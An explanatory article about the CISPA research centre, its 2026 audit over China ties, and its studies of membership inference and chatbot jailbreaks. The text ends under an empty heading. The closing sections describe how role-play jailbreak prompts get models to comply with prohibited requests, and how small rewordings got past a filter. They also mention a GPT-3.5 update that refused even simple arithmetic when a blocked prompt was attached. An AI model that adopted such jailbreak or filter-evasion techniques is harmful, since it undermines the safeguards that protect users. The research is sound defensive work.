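# CISPA's research on trustworthy, private and secure machine learning

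## The centre, its research groups and the 2026 security audit

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security is a publicly funded research centre in Saarbrücken, in the German state of Saarland. Its scientists study cryptography, software flaws, network attacks and the security of machine learning. In machine learning, they investigate how much a trained model reveals about its training data, how users can word prompts to bypass a chatbot's restrictions, and how a competitor can copy a model by collecting its answers. In its *news archive*, CISPA describes its areas as cybersecurity, privacy and artificial intelligence, and says it does both basic and applied research.

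CISPA began in 2011 as a competence centre at Saarland University, with money from the federal research ministry. Its name then stood for Center for IT-Security, Privacy and Accountability. In 2019 it became a full member of the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation, whose members include the aerospace centre DLR and the particle-physics laboratory DESY. Membership gave it permanent public funding and let it hire its own faculty, whereas a university centre of this kind relies largely on temporary grants.

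CISPA is a non-profit company whose shareholders are the federal government and Saarland. The federal government provides 90 percent of the funding and Saarland 10 percent, according to *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026), a list of questions from Green members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. An eight-member supervisory board oversees the management. Karl-Eugen Huthmacher, a former state secretary in the research ministry, has chaired the board since November 2025 (CISPA, 2025).

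The Helmholtz centre was planned to have about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around 50 million euros. A new campus is under construction in St. Ingbert, a town just east of Saarbrücken.

### The research groups

Michael Backes, a cryptographer and professor at Saarland University, was the founding director and ran the centre until 2026. He did much of his work on machine learning with Yang Zhang, who came to Saarbrücken as a postdoctoral researcher in 2017, after a doctorate in Luxembourg, and has led his own group since 2019. Zhang measures how much models leak and how people misuse them once they are public. ML-Leaks made it much easier to test whether a record was in a model's training data. The "Do Anything Now" study collected the prompts that people trade online to get round chatbots' safeguards. Backes and Zhang co-wrote both with other researchers.

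Mario Fritz joined CISPA in 2018 from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, on the same campus, where he had led a computer vision group. He studies the problems that arise when a model receives hostile input or produces convincing fakes. His group helped show early on that a chatbot connected to the web may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a page.

Adam Dziedzic and Franziska Boenisch joined CISPA in September 2023 and together lead the SprintML lab, whose name stands for secure, private, robust, interpretable and trustworthy machine learning. Dziedzic has mainly worked on preventing attackers from using a model's answers to copy it, and Boenisch on protecting the privacy of people whose data is used to train models. The lab's methods address both problems. Both researchers came from the Vector Institute and the University of Toronto, where they developed the defences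 against model copying that they published in 2022, before they joined CISPA.

### Target models, black-box access and the case for publishing attacks

In most of these groups' experiments, a tester has *black-box access* to a *target model*, the trained model being tested or attacked. The tester can send the model inputs and see its outputs, but nothing else. For example, a hospital might train a model on its patients' records and let other clinics use it over the internet. A clinic sends in a record and gets back probabilities, such as 0.91 for diabetes and 0.09 against. It never sees the model's internal values, the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

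Black-box access, which lets a clinic query a model without seeing its internal values, is often unsafe. If the model's predictions are markedly more confident on the records it was trained on than on others, the clinic can make a good guess at who was a patient. If the clinic sends enough records, it can train a rival model on the answers without paying for the original data. These risks depend heavily on how much the model returns. A full list of probabilities contains more information than a bare "yes", and many commercial services return only text. An attack that works with black-box access matters more in practice than one that needs the internal values, because any paying customer could try it.

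The practice of publishing such attacks comes from cryptography. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works, and they trust a cipher only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Security researchers treat models the same way. They usually warn the maker first, then publish so that other groups can check the result and build defences. Their main argument is that an attacker with an ordinary account can find the same attack alone, whereas a patient whose record leaks, or a company that has bought the model, cannot act on a weakness nobody has described. The argument is weaker where no repair exists yet, because publication then helps attackers at once and defenders only later. For that reason, a government may regard the same paper as a public service or as a sensitive export.

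Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences. This research appears at the leading security conferences (CCS, NDSS, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P) and the leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). ML-Leaks appeared at NDSS in 2019 and the "Do Anything Now" study at CCS in 2024. SprintML publishes most of its work at the machine-learning conferences, while Fritz publishes at both kinds of conference.

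Security and machine-learning conferences reward different things. Security reviewers want a threat model that states exactly who the attacker is, what access they have and what counts as success. They like attacks on systems in real use, and may reject a defence over a single case in which it fails. Machine-learning reviewers look for a new method, a theorem or a better score on a shared benchmark, and tend to judge by average performance. Both approaches are reasonable, but each leaves a typical gap. An attack published at a security conference may show that something can happen under stated conditions without showing how often it happens. A defence published at a machine-learning conference may look strong because nobody has yet designed an attack specifically against it.

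### Networks and the 2025 review

CISPA coordinates ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, which is led by Fritz. The network started in September 2022 with EU funding and 26 founding partners, including universities and companies. Its researchers work on guarantees that a model will withstand manipulated input, methods for training a model jointly without pooling the parties' private data, and human control over automated decisions. CISPA said in a June 2025 press release that ELSA would run until August 2026. Its successor is ELSIS. CISPA also holds a summer school on trustworthy AI that brings doctoral students from elsewhere to Saarbrücken, together with ELLIS, a European association of machine-learning laboratories.

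In 2025 the centre received the grade "outstanding" in its first full review as a Helmholtz member, after a good interim review in 2022. CISPA reported the result in a press release on idw, a German science news service. According to the release, Helmholtz reserves that grade for a world-leading position in a field, together with groundbreaking research of wide influence and the potential to disrupt existing markets or social arrangements. CISPA added that the centre was still being built up and that the result would weigh heavily in decisions about its further growth. On 2 June 2026 the centre duly got the prospect of a permanent increase of about 45 million euros a year, which is nearly as much as the whole yearly budget in the founding plans.

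### The 2026 dispute over cooperation with China

The review had graded the science, not whether the centre was protecting sensitive knowledge. The security agencies had apparently had doubts about that for years. Asar and colleagues interpret an answer the research ministry gave in parliament as suggesting that the agencies told the ministry in 2023 of continuing concerns about CISPA. The ministry then reportedly demanded a research security strategy, a set of rules and checks to keep sensitive research from reaching hostile states or their militaries. CISPA first presented one to its supervisory board on 10 June 2026. The ministry wanted it to take effect immediately, with a timetable to follow at the board's next meeting.

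Eight days later, on 18 June, the business newspaper Handelsblatt published its allegations about joint research projects, joint papers and guest stays with possible security implications. According to osna.fm's *German Research Ministry Demands Investigation into Cispa's Alleged Ties to China*, Handelsblatt reported that the centre had worked with Chinese scientists linked to military circles, and with universities that may be on American sanctions lists. The ministry promised a swift and comprehensive review.

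On 22 June the shareholders met and commissioned an external audit, which a forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG took on. They also revocably released Backes from his operational duties until the end of the audit, to rule out any appearance of a conflict of interest. He remained scientific director, and according to CISPA's *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* (2026) he supported the step and welcomed the audit. So the release was a precaution and involved no finding against him. Cooperation with China also paused on 22 June, according to the Greens' questions.

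Members of parliament then questioned the government. In August, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) asked on behalf of the far-right AfD, in *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft*, whether source code, models, training data or security analyses had reached Chinese institutions, and whether anyone had checked the past five years for unusual downloads or unauthorised access. A week later, the Greens asked whether Chinese state programmes had paid for research at CISPA, on what intellectual property terms, and how many researchers had held grants from the China Scholarship Council, whose statutes demand loyalty to the state. They also asked whether anyone had examined sensitive joint papers under export-control and sanctions law before publication, giving as examples the manipulation of AI models, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) and firmware flaws. Another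 of their questions was whether the auditors could look into a possible failure of oversight by the ministry, which sits on the supervisory board.

These questions do not prove anything. Both lists also focus on the number of Chinese researchers in particular groups. The AfD's members argue that Chinese law can oblige citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. That may be a reason to control access to sensitive material, but a person's origin is not evidence that they passed anything on. An auditor can look for evidence in contracts, funding terms, export checks and access logs.

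On 8 September, the government confirmed that the audit would examine how far information had flowed to China (Deutscher Bundestag, *Sonderprüfung zu Vorgängen am CISPA Helmholtz-Zentrum*, 2026). On 17 September, it declined to give details so as not to pre-empt the auditors (Deutscher Bundestag, *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA*, 2026).

The main findings came out on 23 September. The auditors judged that the centre had not protected its data adequately, Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026) reported, but the report itself remained confidential. *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026), drawing on the Bundestag's press service, adds that security-relevant knowledge could have leaked at any time, though the auditors could not confirm that any had. They also found shortcomings in research security and in the centre's management.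 The science journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda, cited in the same article, reported harsher wording: the centre's organisation and technical measures in no way met the need to protect trade secrets from unauthorised disclosure abroad.

The audit found poor security controls but did not establish that anything was stolen, so it does not prove that knowledge reached the Chinese military. It does not quite clear the centre either. An institute with poor controls may also keep poor records, so finding no trace of a leak there is weaker evidence than it would be at an institute that logs every access. The published findings do not concern the correctness of the centre's papers, which other groups can test for themselves.

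Backes left the centre immediately afterwards, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported on 24 September. The August edition of CISPA's *Organigramm* (2026) still listed him as scientific director and CEO, in line with the June terms. It is unclear who has led the centre since.

The federal government and Saarland decided to keep CISPA and reorganise it. Henschel and colleagues report that Markus Weißkopf of the trade newsletter Research.Table sees power moving from the management to the shareholders, and so to politicians. Four days after Backes's departure, members of the SPD, the CDU and the Greens wanted nationwide checks on research security, according to *Politiker fordern Sicherheitscheks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026).

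### Research security and open science

The case for tighter control starts with the subject matter of the research. In June, Marc Henrichmann, a Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, argued that if scientists at a state-funded centre publish on software vulnerabilities, attacks on AI systems and disinformation together with researchers tied to the Chinese military apparatus, this is a security matter of the highest priority (osna.fm, *German Politicians Worry Over CISPA's China Ties Amid Security Concerns*). After the audit, the research minister, Dorothee Bär, said that German science needs to handle research security more professionally, above all for "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. Ludger Santen, president of Saarland University, had gone further in July, saying in *Saar-Uni-Präsident*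 (2026) that limits on academic freedom are unavoidable in security-relevant fields. The China specialist Alicia Hennig, quoted by Henschel and colleagues, thinks academics are somewhat slow to respond to geopolitical risk and links this to their continued attachment to the idea of open science.

Backes responded in a LinkedIn post after he had left. He wrote that people had different ideas of how research works, and that perhaps someone should explain to the public that exchanging information is the main aim of a scientific cooperation that both sides chose to enter. He considers such exchange neither a fault nor a breach of any rule.

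This is a strong reply for published work. A paper at CCS or NeurIPS is open to readers in both Beijing and Berlin, and the European Union's export rules for dual-use technology exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. The reply is weaker against the auditors' criticism, which, as Wiarda reports it, concerned trade secrets. A security centre holds things that it has not published or should not publish yet, such as a flaw that the manufacturer is still repairing, code from a project with a company, or private data that an attack has recovered from a model. A cooperation agreement with one partner gives nobody a right to those. The reply only partly answers the Greens' question about reviews before publication, because a co-author knows the result months before everyone else and sanctions on an institution can apply whatever the topic of the paper.

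Critics of the new controls worry more about what may follow from the CISPA case than about the case itself. In early October an unpublished ten-point plan for stronger research security was circulating. Wiarda called it an attack on the institutional autonomy of research organisations and a challenge to the traditional relationship between state and science in Germany. He also said it conflicted with the May 2025 recommendations of the German Science and Humanities Council, the government's main advisory body on science. Before the affair, members of the left-wing party Die Linke had proposed a test for such measures in a 2025 paper of the Deutscher Bundestag containing questions to the government. Under this test, a security rule has to serve academic freedom and fails if it restricts international exchange and cooperation in a problematic way. Supporters of controls could accept much of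 this test, but they disagree with critics about who should apply it. A centre that vets its own partners knows the science best but has an interest in going ahead, while a ministry has the intelligence reports but may find it safest to refuse.

The public has little evidence for judging between them. The Bundestag's research committee discussed the affair behind closed doors in October. Ronzheimer (2026) reported in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*, in the newspaper taz, that nothing from the meeting became public and that the opposition objected to the secrecy. The audit cost the federal government about 1.7 million euros, according to a government answer that *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026) made public on 25 November. Five days later, Deutscher Bundestag's *Details zum Fall CISPA als Verschlusssache eigestuft* (2026) reported that the government had explained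 its limited reply to the Greens by saying that the audit report is classified. There are sound reasons to keep a list of a security centre's weak points secret, but the classification also means that neither Backes nor the ministry's critics can argue in public from the evidence on which the shareholders acted.

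## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It is possible because training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal values to reduce its error on the training records. At first, the model learns patterns that also hold for new records. With further training, it starts to fit details specific to individual records, so its accuracy on them keeps rising while its accuracy on new ones stalls. This is overfitting, and researchers usually measure it by the gap between the two accuracies. An overfitted model might give a diabetic patient from its training data a 0.99 probability of diabetes, but give a very similar patient who was not in that data only 0.7.

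Anyone who runs such a test already has the person's record but can still learn something new from the result. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, showing that a neighbour's record was in the training data reveals that the neighbour has the disease. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) separates this risk from a broader one. A model that links a visible trait to a genetic disorder lets people draw conclusions about everyone with the trait, including those who never gave their data, and no useful model can avoid that. Membership inference measures only the extra risk that people run by being in the training data.

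### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues also devised the attack from which CISPA's work started. A tester with black-box access cannot see which records were used to train the target model, so the tester builds imitations of it, called shadow models, whose training records are known. The tester trains each shadow model on records similar to the target's, then queries it with those records and an equal number of held-out records. Outputs for the training records are labelled "in" and outputs for the held-out records "out". The tester uses these labelled outputs to train an attack model to tell the two groups apart. Finally, the tester sends the record in question to the target and passes the output to the attack model, which classifies it as "in" or "out".

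The team tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 shopping histories. Half the test records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94 percent against Google's model and 74 percent against Amazon's. The results for Google's service show how closely the attack's success followed overfitting. Precision is the share of records flagged as training data that really were.

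| Training data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 2 customer types | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Purchases, 10 customer types | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Purchases, 50 customer types | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Purchases, 100 customer types | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |
| Census records | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |

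Overfitting does not fully explain the leakage. One Amazon model overfitted more than the Google model for the same 100 customer types, yet it leaked less. Withholding the probabilities did not stop the leakage either. When a purchase model returned only its top answer, the attack's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.66. The attack still did well above chance because the model made different mistakes on members and non-members.

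### ML-Leaks

The attack required between 10 and 100 shadow models, similar data, and either knowledge of the target's design or access to the service that had built it. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) dropped these requirements one after another. Their eight datasets covered handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), faces, newsgroup posts, census records, and people's purchases and movements. They reported precision and recall. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of members that a test flags.

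They began by training one shadow model instead of many. The attacker splits a dataset in half, trains the shadow model on one half, and gives the attack model only the three highest probabilities from each output. On CIFAR-100, this attack reached 0.95 precision and 0.95 recall, while the older method, with ten shadow models and 100 attack models, reached 0.95 and 0.94. An attacker who does not know the target model's type can train shadow models of several types and combine their outputs. Against a neural network trained on purchase data, that reached 0.88 precision and 0.85 recall.

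Next they trained the shadow model on data unlike the target model's. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts still produced an attack on the CIFAR-100 photograph model with 0.94 precision and 0.93 recall. The attack transferred because the attack model receives only three sorted probabilities rather than the posts or photographs, and both overfitted models give one probability far above the rest on their training records. The attack failed to transfer between other pairs of datasets, such as the digits and a version of the purchases with 10 customer types, where the probabilities followed different patterns.

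The last attacker has no shadow model and flags a record if the target's highest probability exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker sends in 1,000 random inputs, such as images of noise, which were certainly not in the training data. A threshold that only 10 percent of these inputs exceed worked well on most datasets. Salem and colleagues also measured the attack without fixing a threshold, using the AUC, which is the chance that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

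The CIFAR-100 figures need careful interpretation because the target model classified only 22 percent of new photographs correctly, 78 percentage points below its accuracy on the training set. The one-shadow attack did no better than guessing on the census data, where the gap was 2 points. But the danger extended beyond poor laboratory models, since the same attack reached 0.90 precision and 0.89 recall against a purchase model built by Google's service.

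Both proposed defences reduce overfitting, which drives the attack. Dropout randomly removes a share of a neural network's connections, here half, at each training step. On CIFAR-100 it cut the one-shadow attack to 0.61 precision and 0.60 recall, while the target model's accuracy fell from 0.22 to 0.21. On more than half the datasets the target's accuracy improved, for example from 0.72 to 0.83 on purchases with 50 customer types. But dropout barely helped the newsgroup model. Model stacking, which also suits models other than neural networks, trains two models on separate parts of the data and a third to combine their answers. It lowered the attack's precision and recall on the newsgroup data by 28 percent, but in several cases, including the purchases, it reduced the target's accuracy more than dropout did.

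### Why average accuracy misleads

Both teams measured precision on test sets in which half the records were members. Someone looking for members in practice rarely has such a set. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 records were in the training data, and that a test has a true positive rate of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent. The test would correctly flag 60 members, but it would also flag 1,980 of the 9,900 non-members. Only about 3 percent of the flagged records would be members, although the same test would have a precision of 75 percent on a half-and-half set.

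Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this weakness into a general criticism. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05 percent of the time about anybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. The simplest known attack, which flags every record on which the target's error is low, also failed to identify members reliably. It was right 60 percent of the time against a good CIFAR-10 model, but only 48 percent of the time among the 1 percent of images it rated most likely to be members, because some photographs are easy for any model, whether or not they were in its training data.

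Their own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, therefore judges each record by its own standard. The tester trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without, and notes the probability *q* that each gives to the correct answer. Because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, the tester converts them to φ = log(*q* / (1 − *q*)), which roughly follows a bell curve. The tester fits one curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, then computes φ for the target and takes the ratio

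Λ = (height of the "in" curve at φ) / (height of the "out" curve at φ).

A high ratio suggests membership. If the curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test finds more members at the same false positive rate.

On CIFAR-10, LiRA improved on the attack by Shokri and colleagues much more at a low false positive rate than in average accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 59.6 to 63.8 percent, while the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent rose from 0.3 to 8.4 percent. Among the 10,000 records above, LiRA's rates would mean about 8 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. At a false positive rate of 0.001 percent, it would find only 2 of the 100 members but would hardly ever flag a non-member.

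Carlini and colleagues did not test ML-Leaks, but its one-shadow attack closely resembles the older method, so it is probably also poor at identifying individual members with confidence. LiRA also requires more computation, because it raised the number of shadow models to 256 after ML-Leaks had reduced it to one or none.

The new standard is still in use. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the true positive rate at low false positive rates as the usual measure, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) ranks LiRA as the best attack for a tester with enough shadow models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (September 2026) reports a method that raises the true positive rate at low false positive rates by more than 25 percent.

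### Image generators

An image generator returns pictures instead of probabilities for a list of categories, so there is no confidence score to examine. *LOGAN* (2017) was the first study of membership inference on such models. *GAN-Leaks* (2019), by Chen, Yu and colleagues at CISPA, developed a simpler test for generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading type. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Developers normally discard the discriminator after training.

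The test uses distance instead of confidence. The tester collects many generated images and finds the one closest to the image in question. A very close match suggests that the image was in the training data, because training pulls the generator's output towards the training images. But any generator can easily match a plain face against a plain background, so the tester measures the same distance for a reference generator trained on other data and subtracts it from the first. LiRA later made a similar correction for easy records.

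The attack's AUC was above 0.95 for two kinds of GAN when the training set held up to 512 celebrity photographs. The attack weakened as the training set grew. Even with access to the generator's internal values, it stopped working beyond about 8,192 records for intensive-care patients and 2,048 for Instagram users' movements, but it still worked for faces at 20,000. The medical result matters most because hospitals often hold few records and may hope to share synthetic ones instead of real ones. Chen and colleagues warned that a generator trained on fewer than 10,000 records is very likely to reveal who was among them. Training with differential privacy weakened the attack but did not stop it. All these results are AUC values, so they do not show how many patients an attacker could identify with near certainty.

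Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, have since displaced GANs in most image services, and copyright has become a second reason for testing. *DIME* (2026) points out that a successful test would let an artist establish whether a model was trained on a particular picture, without access to the developer's files. Artists most need tests that work on the huge collections used in a model's initial training. Existing tests mostly check how well the model can remove noise from the suspect picture, and according to *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026), that signal is much weaker for those collections.

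SprintML responded in 2025 by pooling the evidence from many pictures. Jan Dubiński, Antoni Kowalczuk, Boenisch and Dziedzic built CDI (Copyrighted Data Identification), which tests whether a developer trained a diffusion model on a whole collection. They also attacked autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and found that these leak considerably more about their training data than diffusion models do.

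Generated pictures complicate membership tests because a model may fit its own output as closely as its training data. *MGI* (2026) addresses how to distinguish a model's output from its training data. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) tried membership tests on a related task, tracing a generated picture to the model that made it. The tests attributed many real pictures to one of the generators, even when given the correct labels, which an investigator would normally lack.

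### Language models and flawed test sets

Developers usually train a language model on trillions of words in a single pass, so one sentence leaves little trace. Early tests flagged a text if the model assigned it a high probability, which produced false alarms on simple, predictable sentences. A later test, Min-K% Prob, used only the least probable words in a passage. It achieved an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, a test set with Wikipedia passages from before 2023 as members and passages from later articles as non-members.

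Maini, Jia and colleagues found in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), whose only CISPA author is Dziedzic, that this success came from the test set. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published training data. When members and non-members came from the same period of Wikipedia, the AUC dropped to about 0.5. They then replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that Pythia's developers had held back. Neither half had been in the training data, yet the AUC was again 0.7, because the test was picking up the age of the text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed the problem by showing that simple classifiers could reliably separate members from non-members in such test sets without querying the model.

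That left open whether better attacks would work. LiRA was the obvious candidate, but hardly anyone can afford to train the many language models it requires. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did so in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Boenisch and Dziedzic were two of the sixteen authors, half of whom worked at Google DeepMind. The team trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (internal values) on web text, and used 128 shadow models in each attack.

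LiRA clearly beat guessing, but with a normal single pass through the data, its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and only 0.553 for the largest model. Training a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and an outsider could not train 128 copies of a commercial one, so the attack shows more about what is possible than about what an ordinary customer could do. A low score also does not mean a model is safe, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well the attack works on a text and how easily someone can extract that text from the model.

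### Dataset inference and the problem of proof

After tests on single passages failed, Maini and colleagues turned to dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a whole dataset was used in training. A novelist who suspects a developer of using a book, for example, does not need to know whether one particular sentence was used. A tester can instead add up hundreds of weak signals from across the book.

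The novelist supplies the published text and, as a control set, text of the same kind that the developer cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits each set into two parts. On the first part of each, the tester runs 52 membership tests and fits a linear model that gives the most weight to the tests that best separate the published text from the drafts. The tester then uses these weights to combine the test results for each remaining passage into a single score. A t-test compares the average scores of the two sets and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer had not used the book.

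For the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, 1,000 passages were enough to give p-values below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the training data. These parts ranged from scientific papers to web pages. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, as it would allow one false accusation in ten, but many of the p-values were as low as 10⁻³⁰. The method raised no false alarm when the team compared two sets of held-back text. It needs the model's exact error on each passage, which many services do not reveal, so Maini and colleagues envisage a court or another trusted party running the test.

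The p-value is valid only if the published text and the control set differ in nothing except their use in training. A final chapter is usually more polished than its drafts, so a test might detect the editing rather than the use in training. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) adds that the source of a dataset may no longer exist, and then nobody can produce a matching control set.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection. To convince a judge, the novelist has to show that the test would rarely flag a model trained without the book. Measuring that directly means retraining the model without the book many times, which is impossible for an outsider and far too expensive for almost anyone else. Comparing the book with its drafts doesn't solve the problem, even if the drafts are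 perfectly matched. Reviews and fan sites quote the published version and never the drafts, so the test could flag a model that was trained on those pages but not on the book itself.

This objection is convincing for a model whose training data are secret. It does not affect the Pythia experiments, where the researchers knew what the developers had held back. Zhang and colleagues also described tests that would count as proof, including the recovery of long passages word for word. In another, a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. Later, the tester ranks all the possible numbers by how probable the model rates them. If the developer never used the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to come near the top, so

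false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*,

where *N* is the number of possibilities and *k* the lowest rank that counts as a hit. With a billion possibilities and a cut-off at rank 1,000, the risk of a false accusation is at most one in a million, and nobody has to retrain anything.

The publisher must have added the number in advance, so this does not help with books and articles already online. Lorenzo Rossi and Bartłomiej Marek, working with Boenisch and Dziedzic, have looked for random strings that training data already contain, such as the cryptographic hashes in software repositories. A tester can generate as many equally random strings as needed for a sound control set. The method suits program code much better than novels, which seldom contain such strings.

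## Measuring how well chatbots resist misuse

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers those people prefer. A jailbreak prompt is text that a user writes to get round this training, for example by asking the model to play a character with no rules. Researchers measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. The rate depends on which requests the testers choose, how many attempts they make and how they judge the answers, so two studies of the same attack can report very different figures.

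### Collecting the prompts that people share

Earlier studies had examined fewer than 100 jailbreak prompts, usually from one source, or had generated new ones by computer. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that users were already sharing. They searched three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, and found 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mainly from users' own tags. Three people checked the labels by independently sorting a random sample of 400 prompts, and agreed almost perfectly. The first preprint, from August 2023, covered only 6,387 prompts, and some summaries wrongly describe all of those as jailbreaks.

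Many jailbreak prompts are edited copies of one another. The team compared every pair using the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then ran an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. It found 131 groups, which the team called communities. Only 11 had nine or more prompts. The earliest of these 11 includes the original "Do Anything Now" prompt, which gave the study its name.

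Jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average, so a developer who watched those forums would often have had some warning. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep it off public platforms. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

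### Testing the prompts on six models

For the test questions, the team chose 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, from writing malware to giving personal legal advice. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions about each, and people checked that they were relevant. The team then took five prompts from each of the 11 large groups: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest and two at random. Each model answered every question with every prompt five times, which gives

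13 × 30 questions × 55 prompts × 5 repetitions = 107,250 answers per model.

The test thus used 390 different questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied.

| Model (developer) | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |
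| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |

Five jailbreak prompts achieved a 95 percent attack success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. Most of the prompts were written for ChatGPT, but the best ones worked almost as well on models with other designs and training data.

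The averages are harder to interpret because they include many questions that the models answered even without a jailbreak. Political campaigning had the highest success rate across the six models, at 85.5 percent, followed by legal opinions at 79.4 percent and pornography at 76.1 percent. But GPT-3.5 answered 97 percent of the campaigning questions without a jailbreak, and adding one lowered the figure to 90 percent, partly because some prompts set up a character for whom the request made no sense. OpenAI's policy prohibited these uses, but it had evidently not trained the model to refuse them. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used different questions in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* and also found that refusals depended heavily on the topic. Without a jailbreak, their eight models answered 86 percent of questions about political activities but only 6 percent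 of those about hate and harassment.

The effect of jailbreak prompts is much clearer on questions that a model normally refuses. On average, they raised the share of fraud questions that GPT-3.5 answered from 0.7 to 63 percent, and the share of illegal activity questions from 5 to 52 percent. The most effective prompt raised both to 100 percent.

### Updates, filters and disclosure

The team repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5 percent for the March 2023 version, 67.1 percent for June's and 10.3 percent for November's. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts. The safeguard was easy to get round, as small changes of wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48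 to 86 percent. The update had also barely changed the model's answers to questions asked without a jailbreak prompt, so it seems to have blocked particular texts without making the model more likely to refuse in general.

Separate filters did little to reduce the average success rate on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks a model's answers for prohibited content, lowered it by 9 percentage points, OpenChatKit's filter by 3 and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails by 2. The moderation service did better against the most effective prompts, lowering their success rate by 43 points. A likely weakness of such filters is that they can miss harmful advice phrased in neutral language.

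The team reported its findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT, a website where many of the prompts had appeared. When the team submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the report, though FlowGPT's security team was investigating. The team also released the prompts, and politicians questioned this sort of attack research in the 2026 dispute. Most of the prompts were already on public websites and forums, which limited how much the release could help a malicious user.

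The collection could not include prompts that people kept private, which may last longest. It also doesn't show how often people used jailbreaks to cause harm. All six models date from 2022 or 2023.

### When an answer counts as a success

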